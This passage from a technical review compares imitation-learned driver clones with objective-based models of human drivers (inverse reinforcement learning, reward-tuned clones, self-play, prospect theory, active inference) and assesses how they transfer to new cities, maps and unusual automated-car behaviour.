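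The simulated human's objective rewards progress and penalises being close to other cars, straying from the lane, leaving the road and moving abruptly. The human also has access to the automated car's plan. The objective-based model uses the same features and planning method as the simulated human and has to learn only the weights, which is the most favourable case possible for it. The behaviour-based model is a neural network that predicts the human's actions from both cars' recent movements and the automated car's plan, without assuming any goals. The automated car uses the same kind of planner with both models, and both first learn from a human driving alone.

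Even without further data, the objective-based planner merged in front of the human. Its model of the human included a penalty for being close to other cars, so it predicted that the human would slow down if the automated car moved over. The network had learned from a driver with nobody to react to, and its predictions hardly changed with the automated car's plan. The planner that used it therefore found no way to open a gap, and waited.

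Swamy and colleagues then added recordings in which the automated car drove at constant speed near the human. The objective-based planner improved, but the network's did not, because these recordings showed only mild reactions. Collecting new data with the network in control did not help either. Because the network predicted no strong reaction, the automated car never tried to merge in front of the human, and so never recorded a strong reaction. The network matched the objective-based model only when the researchers added drives by a car that already had the correct model of the human, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. A method that learned to drive the automated car without any model of the human used several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

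The early success of the objective-based model was partly luck. Data from someone driving alone doesn't show how much they mind being close to other cars, but the fitting happened to leave a useful weight on closeness. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting point and no interaction in the data, this model could have been as stuck as the network. Real recordings also give a clone more useful examples than this experiment did, because they contain many drivers who make room for someone merging in front of them.

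### When a wrong prediction produces a better plan

The researchers next changed the simulated human in eight ways, so that the objective-based model's assumptions were wrong.

| Assumption broken | Simulated drivers |
|---|---|
| How the driver plans | Cannot see cars in blind spots; plans one step ahead; swerves away when the automated car angles towards the lane |
| What the driver wants or can do | Minds cars in the same lane more than cars alongside; has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning; dislikes having a car in the blind spot; drives slowly and stops when a car is close behind |
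| That the driver avoids the automated car | Tries to stay in front of it |

With little data, the objective-based planner did better with all of these drivers. With more data, the network matched it in most cases but never did better, even though the objective-based model's predictions were still wrong. This was because the planner looked only a few steps ahead. The invented scores below show how a wrong prediction can help.

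| Automated car's choice | Reward over the next few steps | Reward over the whole drive |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 4 |
| Merge, with the human's true response | 1 | 7 |
| Merge, if the human slowed as predicted | 4 | – |

With an accurate model, the planner scores waiting at 2 and merging at 1, so it waits and ends up with 4. The wrong model raises the score for merging to 4, so the planner merges and ends up with 7. A planner that could look ahead to the end of the drive would merge with the accurate model too. The same thing happened with the driver who tried to stay in front. The objective-based model predicted that this driver would slow down more than they did, which made merging score well even though the planner did not look far enough ahead to count its later benefits.

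Relying on this in traffic would be unwise, because overestimating how readily the other car would yield led to collisions in Mustafa and colleagues' simulated merge. Swamy and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the task. In an earlier version of the task, the automated car came up behind a human driver and tried to make them move aside, and almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. They expect a black-box model to usually perform better, given enough data of the right kind.

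The models trained with the original human driver were also tested with the changed drivers, without retraining. The objective-based model generally transferred better. It performed better with three of the changed drivers than with the original, because they were slower and left more room for the merge, while the network's predictions became poor as the inputs moved away from its training data. The objective-based model also did better than the network with the driver who could not see into blind spots and the one who tried to stay in front. With two other drivers, both models kept their original performance. These results measure how well the automated car drove. They are weaker evidence that the objective-based model's predictions were accurate, because a model that predicts people will make room benefits from any change that slows them down.

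### New exits, new maps and noisy positions

*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) evaluated the predictions themselves, using real drivers from the INTERACTION dataset. The clone is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The objective-based model weighs speed, smoothness, following distance, closeness to others and short-term goals such as stopping at a stop sign, with weights learned by inverse reinforcement learning. Each model takes 10 time steps of movement as input and predicts the next 30.

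The researchers tested the models in three conditions that differed from their training. In the first, the models learned from 1,948 examples of cars leaving a roundabout by one exit, then predicted cars using every exit. In the second, the models learned from about 40,000 examples on one map and were tested on others. In the third, the training covered all the maps, but the researchers added noise to the observed positions during testing. The table gives the average displacement error in metres.

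| Shift | Clone, familiar | Clone, shifted | IRL, familiar | IRL, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.527 | 2.96 | 0.721 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.367 | 1.69 | 0.822 | 1.06 |
| Noisy positions | 0.356 | 7.09 | 0.819 | 1.04 |

The clone was clearly better on familiar data, but its error grew about fivefold on new exits and maps and twentyfold with noise, while the objective-based model's error grew by 11 to 29%. The clone sometimes turned sharply towards the exit it had learned, or drove through obstacles. Even on familiar roads, it tended to predict that a car waiting at a stop sign or in a queue would move; such waiting was rare in the data.

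Both models received the route that the car would take, but only the objective-based model had to follow it. This gave it an advantage that has little to do with goals, because it could not predict the wrong exit if the route was correct, however bad its reward weights were. The comparison does not show how a clone with the same constraint would have done. When the route in the data was wrong, the constraint made the objective-based model follow the wrong route.

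### Detecting when to switch

Each model had the lower error in different conditions, so Sun and colleagues tried using the clone by default and switching to the objective-based model when the clone was likely to fail. They compared several detectors for deciding when to switch, all tuned on the training data.

An ensemble detector uses five copies of the clone, each trained from a different random starting point, and switches away from the clone when their predicted end positions differ widely. A second detector learns to distinguish real training data from imitations, and switches when a car's recent movement does not look like training data. A classifier trained on the clone's own mistakes uses the scene, the recent movement and the clone's prediction to assess whether that prediction is poor. An online detector compares the clone's prediction with what the driver then does.

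| Method | Error on the familiar exit | Error on new exits |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.55 m | 1.27 m |
| Unfamiliar movement | 0.52 m | 0.91 m |
| Classifier | 0.54 m | 0.68 m |
| Online, after 5 steps | 0.49 m | 0.82 m |
| Online, after 30 steps | 0.42 m | 0.62 m |

On the new exits, the classifier's error was 0.68 metres, lower than either model's alone. It had not been trained on those exits, but it had learned to recognise signs of a bad prediction, such as a path that leaves the road or passes a stop sign without stopping. It could still miss a wrong prediction that looks plausible. With noisy positions, its error was 1.06 metres, no better than using the objective-based model all the time.

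The best result in the table comes from watching all 30 steps. By then the predicted period is over, so R could not use the method to plan, but the result shows how well near-perfect switching could do. After five steps the detector is more useful but less reliable.

The ensemble missed failures because its members made similar wrong predictions. They had the same design and training examples, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the training procedure also led them to similar solutions. If all five have learned to predict that cars will take the old exit, they will give almost the same end position for a car taking a new one, and the detector will report no problem. Cheng and colleagues raised the same objection to using several similar models as a safety backup.

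Counting only correct decisions would have hidden this weakness. On the new exits, the ensemble made the right choice in 83% of cases and the classifier in 85%, yet the ensemble's average error was almost twice as large. In some of the cases the ensemble missed, the clone was wrong by many metres.

### Large models in new cities

The networks in both studies were tiny and learned from little data by today's standards, but *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) still describes performance as sensitive to the places and road users in the training data. It distinguishes domain generalisation, where a model has to work in a new place with no data from it, from domain adaptation, where the model can use some local data, often without labels. The two are easily confused in reports of "transfer".

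The largest set of comparisons, which concerns the harder task, comes from *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (Westny, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026). They trained a reduced version of QCNet, a leading prediction network, on each of 24 datasets and tested it on all the others, giving 552 pairs. A separate network summarised every scene as a list of numbers, so that each dataset formed a cloud of points. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how poorly the training cloud covered the test cloud. The pairs ranked in nearly the same order by this measure as by prediction error, with a correlation of 0.81. The difference in average speed alone gave a correlation of 0.62.

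One dataset can cover another much better than the reverse. The divergence was 358 when the Waymo Open Motion Dataset was used to cover nuScenes, a smaller dataset from Boston and Singapore, and 36,602 the other way round. Geographic distance is a poor guide to how similar two datasets are. Motorway recordings from China resembled the older American ones from US-101 and I-80 more than the German ones, perhaps because traffic flowed similarly. A developer could therefore use a sample of local recordings to estimate how badly a predictor will do in a new place before relying on it there.

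Adapting the predictor to new data can make it less accurate on the data it learned from before. Westny and colleagues retrained models on a second dataset and tested them again on the first. In 20 such pairs, the models generally lost more accuracy on the first dataset when the two differed more. If R's predictor learns the habits of a new city in this way, it also needs to be tested again in the old one.

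*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* gives evidence on whether a simple objective can help. It moved a cloned policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road, and used it to control every moving vehicle in nine-second simulations. Vehicles reached their destinations 42% of the time, compared with 55% for a clone trained on 3,200 local scenes. Those scenes total only eight hours of traffic, so this is a weak test of what local recordings can do.

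The researchers then let the Boston policy practise among copies of itself on Singapore's map. It earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. It was also penalised for departing from the original clone's behaviour. Its success rate rose to between 87 and 94%, depending on the version, and its score on Waymo's realism measure rose from 0.68 to about 0.76. The same reward also worked for policies moved from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh.

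Most of the original failures came from the road layout. The cloned vehicle left the road in 36% of cases and was involved in a collision in only 4%. After practice, both figures were below 1%. A reward for little more than reaching the destination, staying on the road and not crashing can correct such errors because it applies in any city.

However, practising with that reward in Boston helped the policy much less in Singapore. The reward was equally valid in both cities, but the policy had learned responses from it that suited Boston. An objective-based predictor has an advantage over a policy with fixed responses, whether learned from recordings or from rewards, because it recalculates the driver's best action in each new scene.

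A policy trained from scratch in Singapore with the simple reward and no human examples reached its destination almost every time. It also scored higher for realism than either clone, though lower than the adapted policy. This shows how badly the clones drove after so little training, but it does not show that drivers in Singapore want only the three things in the reward. According to the paper, local driving culture is hard to learn from a map. If drivers there make room for merging cars differently, the reward does not account for it.

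*A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles for Automated Driving* (2026) trained simulated drivers by imitation and then refined them with rewards. At an intersection they had never encountered, these drivers matched recorded interactions better on all five measures than an earlier leading model that had been trained there. After one pass through the local data, they came close to a version trained there from the start. These results are encouraging but involve only one pair of intersections.

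*Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) tested planners built on vision-language models, which process images together with text. A planner trained in one city predicted that its own car would travel 12.5 metres in three seconds in another city, where the true distance was 15.3 metres. The paper attributes this underestimate to slower traffic in the training city. In a second example, the error was 31 metres, mostly because the planner gave its answer in the coordinate system of its training data. It placed the car 15 metres to the side instead of 27 metres ahead. The researchers picked both scenes for their large errors, but the second still shows that an apparent failure to understand local driving can be a mismatch in data formats.

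### What more data improves

Small datasets can make a simple method look unusually robust. *TrajEvo* (2025) used a language model to evolve short rules for predicting how pedestrians move. These rules beat all the deep networks in the comparison on a dataset that none of the methods had trained on. The training datasets were small by the standards of driving research, and the rules don't infer anyone's objective, so the result mainly shows that a network trained on little data can overfit to one place.

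At the other extreme, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's cars with human drivers at the wheel. That is more than 50,000 times as much as the clone in Singapore had. They trained 84 models with up to 118 million parameters and found that the prediction loss, L, falls with the amount of computation, C, roughly as

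L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computation does not remove. Each further improvement therefore costs more than the last. The floor may reflect how unpredictable people are, or it may come from overlapping examples and limited input. Baniodeh and colleagues could not tell which.

Larger models also drove better in 30-second closed-loop simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell along with the loss as computation increased. A clone's own small errors create some of the unfamiliar situations it faces, and scale appears to help with those.

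It is less clear whether scale helps in a new city, because the study leaves new areas to future research. Models trained only on the movements of surrounding road users could also predict Waymo's own car reasonably well. Ten miles of observing others were as useful as two or three miles of recordings that included the car itself. A company might therefore learn a good deal about a new city by recording its traffic. But all the data came from the same fleet, so the observed cars were driving in the same places and conditions as Waymo's.

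A falling average loss is also weak evidence about rare events. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre occurs once in a million examples, and a larger model halves its loss on that manoeuvre from 10 to 5. The average loss falls by only 0.000005, too little to notice. The model could equally get worse at the manoeuvre while its average improved. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) notes that realistic dangerous behaviour in closed loop remains underexplored. Objective-based models can at least produce a response to a rare event, but Khakpour and colleagues found that ordinary traffic hardly reveals how strongly drivers weigh conflicts, so both methods lack evidence about rare, dangerous situations.

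### Automated cars that behave unusually

An automated car can also create an unfamiliar situation on a familiar road. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) describes a traffic model that sent the leading car through a junction without slowing when it controlled every vehicle. The researchers then made the leading car follow its recorded behaviour, stopping as the light turned yellow, and left the model in control of the others. The car behind did not react and drove into it. The researchers conclude that existing models are biased towards scenes in which the model controls every vehicle.

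ReactSim-Bench, the test with changed paths for the automated car, confirms this on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on more than 640,000 scenes, so a lack of ordinary driving data probably doesn't explain the result. Besides collisions, they counted vehicles that came within half a second of hitting the automated car at current speeds. With SMART, this count rose from 0.06 per scene when the model controlled every car to 0.40 when the automated car took a changed path.

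Accuracy on recordings again predicted these responses poorly. CTG, an early diffusion model, had an average position error of 1.94 metres, compared with 2.55 metres for the trajectory predictor MTR. But when the automated car's path changed, CTG's vehicles hit it about four times as often as MTR's did. A developer who chose between the two by error on recordings would pick the worse one for testing new software.

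Any objective-based model with a sensible collision penalty should predict that a driver brakes behind a car stopping for a yellow light. A simple car-following rule would predict this too, but it can fail when the important car comes from the side. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced rule-based traffic with a learned model and replayed the human driver's recorded path through both kinds of traffic. The path scored 75.9 points among the rule-based cars and 94.3 among the learned ones. In one example, a rule-based car forced its way through a junction without taking the other car into account, while the learned traffic yielded.

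Learned models have also improved considerably. With an outside planner controlling the automated car, other vehicles in *AutoWorld* collided with one another at a rate of 8.9%, compared with 22.0% for the older Nexus model. But 8.9% is still too high to be realistic, because real drivers crash far less often.

### The comparisons still missing

None of these newer studies tests a large clone and a carefully fitted objective-based model in the same unfamiliar scenes. The Singapore experiment comes closest, but its clones learned from very little data, and the researchers chose the reward instead of inferring it from drivers. Someone could repeat the roundabout test of Sun and colleagues with a network trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of driving data. Both models would need the same map and constraint to follow the route, so that any difference in performance could be attributed to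 the objective.

A fair test in a new city would also give both models the same amount of local data. An objective-based model has perhaps ten weights to adjust and might need only an hour of recordings. A large network might need more, or almost none if its training already covered similar traffic. The present results don't show how much local data it would take for one model to start outperforming the other.

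ReactSim-Bench still has no human result to compare against for unusual automated cars. Researchers could put drivers in a simulator, let R push into a closing gap, and record whether they brake, swerve or refuse to yield. They could then use each model to predict those responses and have R plan with the predictions. Choosing between the two methods requires a study that uses real drivers and also measures the effect on planning. Swamy and colleagues measured that effect with a simulated human, and Sun and colleagues used real drivers but did not measure it.

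## Models that combine imitation, rewards and psychology

A system that switches between a clone and an objective-based model has the weaknesses of whichever one it is using at the time. Many newer designs combine the two approaches in a single model. Developers can start with a clone and use a reward to discourage its worst behaviour, or they can let simulated drivers learn from rewards among copies of themselves while keeping their behaviour closer to human data. Researchers who study drivers have instead built models from what people can perceive, what they expect others to do and how much risk they accept.

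### Adjusting a clone with a reward

A reward can correct a clone that crashes too often, but optimising the reward alone would discard the human habits that the clone has learned. A common compromise is to look for the policy π that maximises

expected reward − λ × D(π, clone)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities depart from the clone's, and λ sets the cost of departing. For a single choice, the best policy is

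π(a|s) ∝ clone's probability of a × exp(r(s,a)/λ)

If the clone gave every action the same probability, this would be the noisy-rational formula with β = 1/λ. The clone adds information about what people usually do, regardless of the reward.

Suppose the clone of M's driver eases off with probability 73% and holds speed with probability 27%, as in the earlier recordings. The modeller assigns a reward of −1 to holding speed and 0 to easing off.

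| λ | Probability that M holds speed |
|---|---|
| Extremely large | 27% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% |

With a very large λ, the reward has no effect and all of the clone's mistakes remain. As λ approaches zero, only the reward matters, so nearly every simulated driver eases off and any error in the reward has its full effect. An action with zero probability under the clone keeps zero probability for any value of λ.

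*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* introduced CRAFT in June 2026. CRAFT applies this formula while the simulation is running. It targets a fault in recordings made from cars, in which a filmed car may brake for an obstacle that the filming car's sensors cannot see. A model trained to imitate such recordings can learn to stop for no visible reason, and then stop on an empty road.

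To find such faults, the researchers took 15,000 recorded scenes and had a clone, SMART with CAT-K, simulate each one 32 times. A program then labelled each road user's behaviour at every step. It labelled about 13% of the steps abnormal because the road user collided, left the road, drove the wrong way, jerked back and forth, stopped without a reason or disobeyed a signal. A second network learned from these labels to score behaviour from 0 to 1. In a new simulation, CRAFT takes the clone's 32 most probable movements for each road user and multiplies each probability by exp(2 × score). This makes a movement that scores 1 more likely by a factor of 7.4 relative to one that scores 0.

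| | Clone | Clone with CRAFT | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a collision | 15.7% | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Scenes where a vehicle leaves the road | 19.5% | 16.6% | 14.4% |
| Scenes with a signal violation | 36.5% | 26.6% | 20.7% |
| Waymo realism score | 0.765 | 0.719 | – |
| Average position error | 3.88 m | 3.55 m | – |
| Error of the closest simulation | 1.99 m | 3.34 m | – |

The paper's headline figures, 31.2% fewer collisions and 33.2% fewer violations, come from different clones. The collision figure is for SMART with CAT-K, whose violations fell by 27%, and the violation figure is for SMART without CAT-K.

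The researchers argue that the realism score penalises CRAFT unfairly, because it rewards a close match to the recording even when the recorded driver was reacting to something hidden. In one scene, the real car slowed and then disappeared from the sensors' view. The clone copied it, stopped in the middle of an empty road and scored 0.612. With CRAFT, the car kept going, which was more sensible but scored 0.510.

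This is a fair criticism of the score, but the position errors suggest another problem, which is that CRAFT's 32 simulated futures have become nearly identical. The closest of them was only 0.2 metres more accurate than the average one, compared with 1.9 metres for the clone. A developer who tested R in this traffic would see M behave in much the same way every time.

The researchers also varied β, the strength of the adjustment. Collisions occurred in 15.3% of scenes when β was 0.2, 10.8% when it was 2 and 31.1% when it was 20. The last figure is twice the rate of the unadjusted clone. This is probably because the scoring network is wrong about 15% of the time, and at a high β, small errors in its scores outweigh what the clone learned from people.

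*ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) retrains the clone instead of correcting its choices during the simulation. The clone proposes several paths for a car, and the simulator plays each one forward, updating the other cars' predicted paths at every step so that those cars can react. RIFT, the method ForSim builds on, did not simulate most of these reactions. Training then makes a path more probable if it earns more reward than the group average, and less probable if it earns less.

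ForSim has no λ. It limits how much each update can change the policy from the previous version, but many small updates could still take the policy far from the original clone. Imitation is a stronger restraint, because it still supplies a car's possible paths, while the retraining changes how the network ranks them.

In the CARLA simulator, the original clone averaged 5.06 collisions per kilometre over three random seeds, RIFT 6.83 and ForSim 3.95. The results varied so much between seeds that ForSim's advantage over the clone may be chance. All three rates are far too high for realistic traffic. Chen and colleagues report that realism did not decline, but one of their metrics, the Shapiro–Wilk statistic, only measures how closely speeds and accelerations follow a bell curve, which they need not do in human driving.

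### Whether the correction also removes human error

Real drivers also stop for no good reason, cross lines and miss signals. CRAFT's labelling program counts a car that stays still at a green light as a violation, whether the driver is looking at a phone or waiting for a pedestrian to finish crossing. The program finds violations in 20.7% of the scenes in the recorded traffic and collisions in 5.2%. Hardly any of those collisions can be real, since crashes are so rare. Most probably come from small errors in the recorded positions, which make two vehicles seem to overlap. The violations are harder to interpret because they may include both measurement errors and real behaviour.

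CRAFT's rates are still higher than those of recorded traffic, so it has not made drivers too well behaved overall. But the mix of errors could still be wrong. The scoring network's training labels do not distinguish simulation faults from human lapses, so it may suppress both the car that stops on an empty road and the driver who is slow to notice a green light. Only the slow driver is a useful test for R, which has to cope with such drivers. A modeller who wants realistic errors should therefore aim for the human rate of each type of error instead of zero. Estimating those rates would require people to check a sample of the recorded "violations" by hand.

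### Learning by driving among copies

In self-play, simulated road users all learn at the same time, usually by sharing one network. They start out driving badly and adjust their behaviour to earn more reward, so the traffic around each of them improves during training. *TerraZero*, published in July 2026, trains cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians this way without human demonstrations, using real data only for the maps. The simulator penalises collisions, leaving the road and driving the wrong way. It also adds roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalkers, and varies the reward weights, vehicle sizes and handling between episodes.

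The resulting policy scored 70.9 out of 100 as the automated car's planner on InterPlan, a test of difficult situations such as accident sites and overtaking with oncoming traffic. The best earlier planner scored 63.7. A separate version controlled all the traffic in Waymo's realism test, where *TerraZero* compares it with a clone and three other self-play systems. The figures below are for vehicles.

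| Model | Use of human driving data | Realism | Error of the closest simulation | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART with CAT-K | Learns directly from recordings | 0.766 | 1.47 m | 6.0% |
| SPACeR | Self-play with a penalty for departing from a token model | 0.741 | 4.10 m | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 6.07 m | 0.6% |
| HR-PPO | Self-play with a penalty for departing from a clone | 0.716 | 12.25 m | 4.4% |
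| PPO | Self-play with recorded starting points and goals | 0.710 | 12.73 m | 3.8% |

SPACeR and HR-PPO anchor self-play to human data, with the same kind of trade-off that λ controls in a reward-tuned clone. HR-PPO hardly improves on plain self-play, while SPACeR gains 0.031 in realism and cuts the position error by two-thirds. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* found a gain of similar size. TerraZero, which has no anchor, matches SPACeR for vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists it scores 0.688 and SPACeR scores 0.729. Perhaps recordings matter more there because the map and the traffic rules are a weaker guide to how people walk and cycle.

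TerraZero's traffic is more human than the clone's in one respect, because real drivers almost never crash within eight seconds. But there are many ways to avoid a crash, and people use only some of them. In the earlier merging game, both "R merges and M eases off" and "R waits and M holds speed" were stable outcomes. Copies of one network could settle on the first and merge perfectly every time. If R's software learned to drive among them, it would rely on M easing off, but 27 drivers in a hundred hold speed. Varying the reward weights makes the simulated drivers less uniform, but it does not match the proportions of considerate and pushy drivers to those on the road.

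Policies trained by self-play can learn a driving convention from the map. TerraZero's policies drive on the left where the lanes run that way, though nobody trained them specifically to do so. However, the simulated drivers never look at a phone or forget to check a mirror unless the developer adds such lapses.

### Plans, beliefs and a limit on risk

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, start from the idea that drivers don't constantly search for the best action. They make a plan and keep to it until it feels too risky. The plan is a constant acceleration for the next six seconds, chosen to minimise

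Σ [(speed − preferred speed)² + acceleration²]

Each driver forms a belief about where the other car will be, based on its position, speed and recent acceleration. The belief combines a narrow bell curve for likely positions with a wide one for surprises such as emergency braking, and both widen if the other car has behaved inconsistently. The perceived risk, which takes the place of a safety term, is the probability that the driver's planned position will overlap with the other car's position. When the risk exceeds the driver's upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan that lowers it. When the risk has stayed below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns to the preferred speed.

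The human data came from nine pairs of people in a simulator with a view from above. Each pair completed 110 merges at about 10 m/s, controlling only their acceleration. The cars would have collided if neither driver had acted, and nobody had right of way. In one pair, the driver on the left usually avoided the collision while the driver on the right did almost nothing. The model reproduces this with upper risk thresholds of 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right. As the cars converge and the risk reaches 0.49, the left driver changes speed, which often lowers the risk before it reaches 0.63.

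In this model, the two drivers differ only in how much risk they tolerate, and neither considers the other's welfare. A social value orientation (SVO) model might instead call the left driver prosocial and the right driver egoistic. The risk threshold isn't necessarily a personality trait, because everyone drove with the same partner throughout and the left driver may have learned that the right driver never gave way.

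Siebinga and colleagues compared their model with people. The model crashed in 29 of 990 merges, and people in 28. In merges without a crash, the average gap was 4.8 metres for the model and 4.5 metres for people. Both tended to hold one acceleration for a while and then switch to another. The model also reproduced how a projected lead and a faster start affect who goes first, although speed had a weaker effect than in people. Mohammad and colleagues later checked the same two cues in language models. In one condition, a simulated driver misread the other's braking and came to a complete stop in two of ten merges, which no human did.

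The researchers estimated the thresholds from each driver's change of speed in the first second after gaining control, so the later gaps and outcomes are a partial test of the model. However, they adjusted several other parameters by hand to match the human data, and did not test the model on new drivers or against a clone. The thresholds are also hard to estimate, because a merge shows only whether a driver's threshold was crossed, and the strength of the reaction does not indicate how high the threshold was.

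Siebinga and colleagues say the model doesn't assume rationality, but it still contains an objective, since each new plan minimises a cost. It differs from the usual reward model mainly in that drivers optimise only occasionally and treat risk as a limit instead of trading it against speed.

A more realistic version adds steering and a proper merge lane. Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework*, ran it 900 times, under nine combinations of gap and speed. As in an earlier simulator study with people, the merging car went first more often when the initial gap was larger and the speed difference smaller. How often it went first differed substantially from the human study in three of the nine conditions. The human participants had made a single decision without a second driver to respond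 to, so a close match was perhaps unlikely.

Like real drivers, the simulated drivers tended to let a small gap grow after merging into it. This result is more convincing because nobody designed the model to produce it. But the outcomes were extremely sensitive to the amount of noise in the drivers' perception of speed. Too little made every merge under the same conditions turn out alike, and too much caused an unrealistic number of crashes. Siebinga and colleagues also say that such models are still too slow to use easily in a car's planner.

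### Prospect theory and distorted probabilities

Besides giving losses extra weight, people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, according to prospect theory. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, apply it to drivers entering a roundabout. They first learn reward weights by inverse reinforcement learning, and then fit the function

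w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

which converts the actual probability p that the other car yields into the weight the driver gives it. At the fitted γ of 0.67, a 5% chance counts as about 12%, and a 90% chance counts as about 76%. If M's driver has this bias, a remote chance that R will stop has too much influence on the decision, and a near certainty has too little.

The fitted model does not test the other half of the theory. Sun and colleagues set the reference point at zero, so every outcome counts as a gain and the model can't measure how much drivers mind losses. The paper's formula also applies w(p) to the case where the other car doesn't yield, although p is the probability that it yields. This may be a misprint, but if the software does the same, γ doesn't have the meaning the paper gives it.

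Sun and colleagues compared the prospect-theory model with a neural network, whose accuracy depended heavily on how they split the data. They cut 67 encounters into 2,680 one-second clips. When they shuffled all the clips before dividing them into training and test sets, the network predicted 97% of decisions correctly, because clips from the same encounter appeared in both sets. When they kept each encounter's clips in the same set, its accuracy fell to 65%. The prospect-theory model scored 95.45%, and a simple rule based on which car would arrive first scored 81.82%, but they do not state how they tested either one. The percentages fit 21 and 18 correct answers out of 22, so the model's advantage over the rule may amount to three decisions.

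The model also uses the noisy-rational formula to turn the distorted values into probabilities. It therefore corrects one assumption about how people judge risk but still assumes that, apart from random slips, they choose whatever looks best to them.

### Active inference

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprise. In driving models based on it, the driver chooses actions that should lead to preferred situations and reduce uncertainty. If a lorry hides the ramp, M's driver may slow down to get a better view. Under a reward for progress, comfort and distance, this would look like caution, whereas in active inference the information is valuable in itself. Sadigh and colleagues used a similar reward for learning about other drivers, but they gave it to the automated car rather than the human driver.

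Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, score each action by its expected free energy:

G = distance from the preferred situation + uncertainty about what the driver will observe

with both terms added up over the planning horizon. An action's probability is proportional to exp(−G), so this is again a noisy-rational choice, made by a driver whose beliefs may be wrong.

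Their study is one of the few to compare such a model directly with clones. It used 1,254 recordings of cars following one another on a Chinese motorway, from the INTERACTION dataset. One clone used only the current observation, and another also used the history. On lanes like those in training, the active-inference model predicted the driver's next acceleration better than either clone. On the opposite carriageway, where traffic was faster and sparser, there was no significant difference. In closed loop, the simpler clone followed the human paths most closely on both carriageways. The active-inference model came second, ahead of the clone that used the history and a standard car-following rule. On the busier carriageway, the active-inference model's collision rate varied widely between training runs, while the car-following rule had no collisions.

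The theory therefore gave no clear gain in accuracy. Its advantage is that a modeller can inspect the parts. The fitted driver preferred to stay about 18 metres behind the car in front, at the same speed, which is plausible. But Wei and colleagues point out that a modeller cannot separate preferences from beliefs using the data, because a driver who likes a short gap and a driver who expects the gap to widen behave in the same way. Wei and colleagues add a term that favours beliefs that predict the traffic accurately. This makes the fit more stable but makes it harder to represent a driver who is badly mistaken.

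Experiments on perception can supply some of what recordings lack. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, include the fact that people judge a closing gap largely from how fast the car ahead grows in their field of view. For a car of width W at distance d, closing at speed v, this rate is roughly

W × v / d²

Doubling the distance cuts the signal produced by a given closing speed to a quarter. The simulated driver cannot detect a signal below a threshold, so a driver who brakes late for a distant hazard may be careful but unable to see the danger sooner.

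The rest of the model resembles Siebinga and colleagues' merging model. The driver expects others to obey the rules until they visibly break them, makes a new plan only when enough surprise has built up, and takes 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. Schumann and colleagues, who work at TU Delft and Waymo, adjusted the parameters by hand to match human reactions to a braking car ahead and to an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then used the same values for a third emergency, in which a car fails to give way at a junction. They report that the model closely reproduced when people reacted and whether they braked or swerved. This is encouraging evidence that the model transfers to the kind of event that is rare in clones' training data.

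However, the researchers wrote the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario, so the adaptation to the new one was partly their work. The other car also never responded to the driver. According to the paper, seeking information was of little use in these emergencies, so they barely test the feature that most distinguishes active inference from other models. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), on which this model builds, examined that feature more directly, through blocked views and tasks that take a driver's attention off the road. On the ramp, M's driver may face all of these difficulties at once, while a car alongside is also reacting.
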